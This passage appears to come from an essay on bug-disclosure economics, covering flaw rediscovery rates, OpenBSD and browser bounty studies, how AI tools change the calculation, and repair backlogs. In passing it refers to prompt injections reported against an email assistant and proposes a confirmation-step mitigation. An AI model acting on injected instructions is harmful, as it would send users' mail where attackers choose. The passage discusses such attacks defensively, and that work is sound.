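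A 7.7% chance of rediscovery is too large to ignore, but it doesn't refute Rescorla by itself. Under his inequality, it would justify a report only if the secret phase did at least about 12 times as much damage as the public one. The chance of rediscovery would be higher over a program's whole life than in the months before a fix, so the real threshold is lower. But some people who rediscover a flaw will report it instead of exploiting it, which raises the threshold.

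In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's other claim, that the supply of flaws barely shrinks. They tracked flaws that were already in the 1998 code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Unlike Rescorla, they could use the code's history to establish when each flaw had entered it. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end.

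Progress was still slow. Half of the old flaws reported had taken at least 2.6 years to find, which is close to Rescorla's best case. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the decline was real than about its speed. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people had searched, so part of the decline may have occurred because people lost interest in searching. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, though newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

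OpenBSD had time to benefit from its repairs because it kept much of its old code. At the end of the first study, 61% of its lines hadn't changed since the beginning. AI developers replace their models much more often, and an old model's resistance to attacks doesn't automatically carry over to a new one. But developers can reuse the attacks and the attackers, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5.2.

A system can also become safer without its count of flaws falling. OpenBSD's developers added protections that made many memory flaws harder to exploit, even though the flaws remained. Similarly, if the email assistant had to get confirmation before writing to a new address, researchers could report just as many injections as before, but each would do less damage.

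### Who finds the same flaw in a browser

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed about 31,000 security reports on Firefox and Chromium, which gave them far more data on rediscovery than Ozment had. The table separates flaws in the stable releases that most people use from flaws in the development releases that mainly testers use.

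| Browser and release | Flaws that someone else found again | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 81 days |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 days |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 74 days |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 days |

The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more time other people have to find it, so the low rediscovery rate for Chromium's development releases may partly reflect fast repairs. Many rediscoveries came within days of the first report, and the rest were spread over a long period. Atefi and colleagues concluded that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for years. Fixing an easily found flaw within a few days should therefore prevent more harm than fixing an equally serious but harder-to-find one just as fast.

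Bug hunters may not search in the same places as attackers. The Firefox component where attackers had exploited the most flaws rarely appeared in reports from outsiders. Out of more than 26,000 distinct flaws, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had used. Attackers may never have found or wanted most of the others, or the fixes may have come in time. The records can't separate these explanations because they don't include attacks that fixes prevented.

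The study gives clearer support for using outsiders, who reported significantly different kinds of flaw from the companies' own staff. This means the companies weren't just paying for what their employees would have found anyway. A report is most valuable to a company if an attacker would soon have found the flaw and no other defender would have found it first.

### How AI changes the calculation

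AI tools probably raise *p*, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw. In 2005, Ozment listed similar tools as one reason for rediscovery. Many duplicate reports about the Linux kernel led Linus Torvalds to conclude that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). If *p* is close to 1, keeping a flaw secret protects almost nobody. Rescorla wrote in 2004 that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile even if routine reports weren't.

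The public phase can also do much less harm when the product is hosted. The email company can add the missing ownership check to its own servers before the flaw becomes public. *C*_pub is then close to zero, so reporting the flaw is worthwhile even if the chance of rediscovery is small. But a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so old copies stay vulnerable.

The same duplication makes many individual reports less valuable. If five other people will report a bug by evening, the first report saves the company only a few hours. Torvalds complained that kernel developers were spending their time forwarding AI reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier. A company that pays for such findings mostly hears about bugs slightly sooner, which helps little if the reports then wait in a queue.

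### Flaws that wait for repair

Sprague wrote in July 2026 that organisations on HackerOne had cut the time they took to fix critical flaws by roughly 70% in a year. Their backlog of critical flaws grew anyway, because discovery had sped up even more. She argues that the delay comes mainly before the repair, while someone confirms the flaw, judges what it threatens, sends it to the right team and decides how urgent it is.

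The arithmetic partly supports Sprague. A team that needs 70% less working time for each repair can make more than three times as many. HackerOne's figures for March 2026 suggest that the number of serious flaws had about doubled in a year, so faster repairs alone should have kept up. But Sprague doesn't define the time to fix or give the size of the backlog. If the average includes only flaws already fixed, teams could lower it by doing the easy repairs first and leaving the others waiting.

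HackerOne now gives priority to reports from researchers with good records. This helps good reports from known researchers reach the company sooner, but Sprague acknowledges that everyone else waits longer. The change also doesn't add anyone to fix the flaws.

A growing backlog can cancel the benefit of finding more flaws. Suppose a company can fix ten critical flaws a month and already has 60 waiting. If it takes them in order, a new one waits six months, and an attacker with the same tools may find it first. Paying for another ten reports a month would lengthen the wait without fixing anything sooner, unless some of the new flaws were serious enough to go to the front. The company would probably do better to spend the money on people who can confirm and fix the flaws already reported.

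Fixing a flaw in a model may have to wait until the next round of training. In the meantime, the email company can protect its customers by adding the confirmation step on the day it verifies the injection. It can remove the step if a later model proves harder to mislead.
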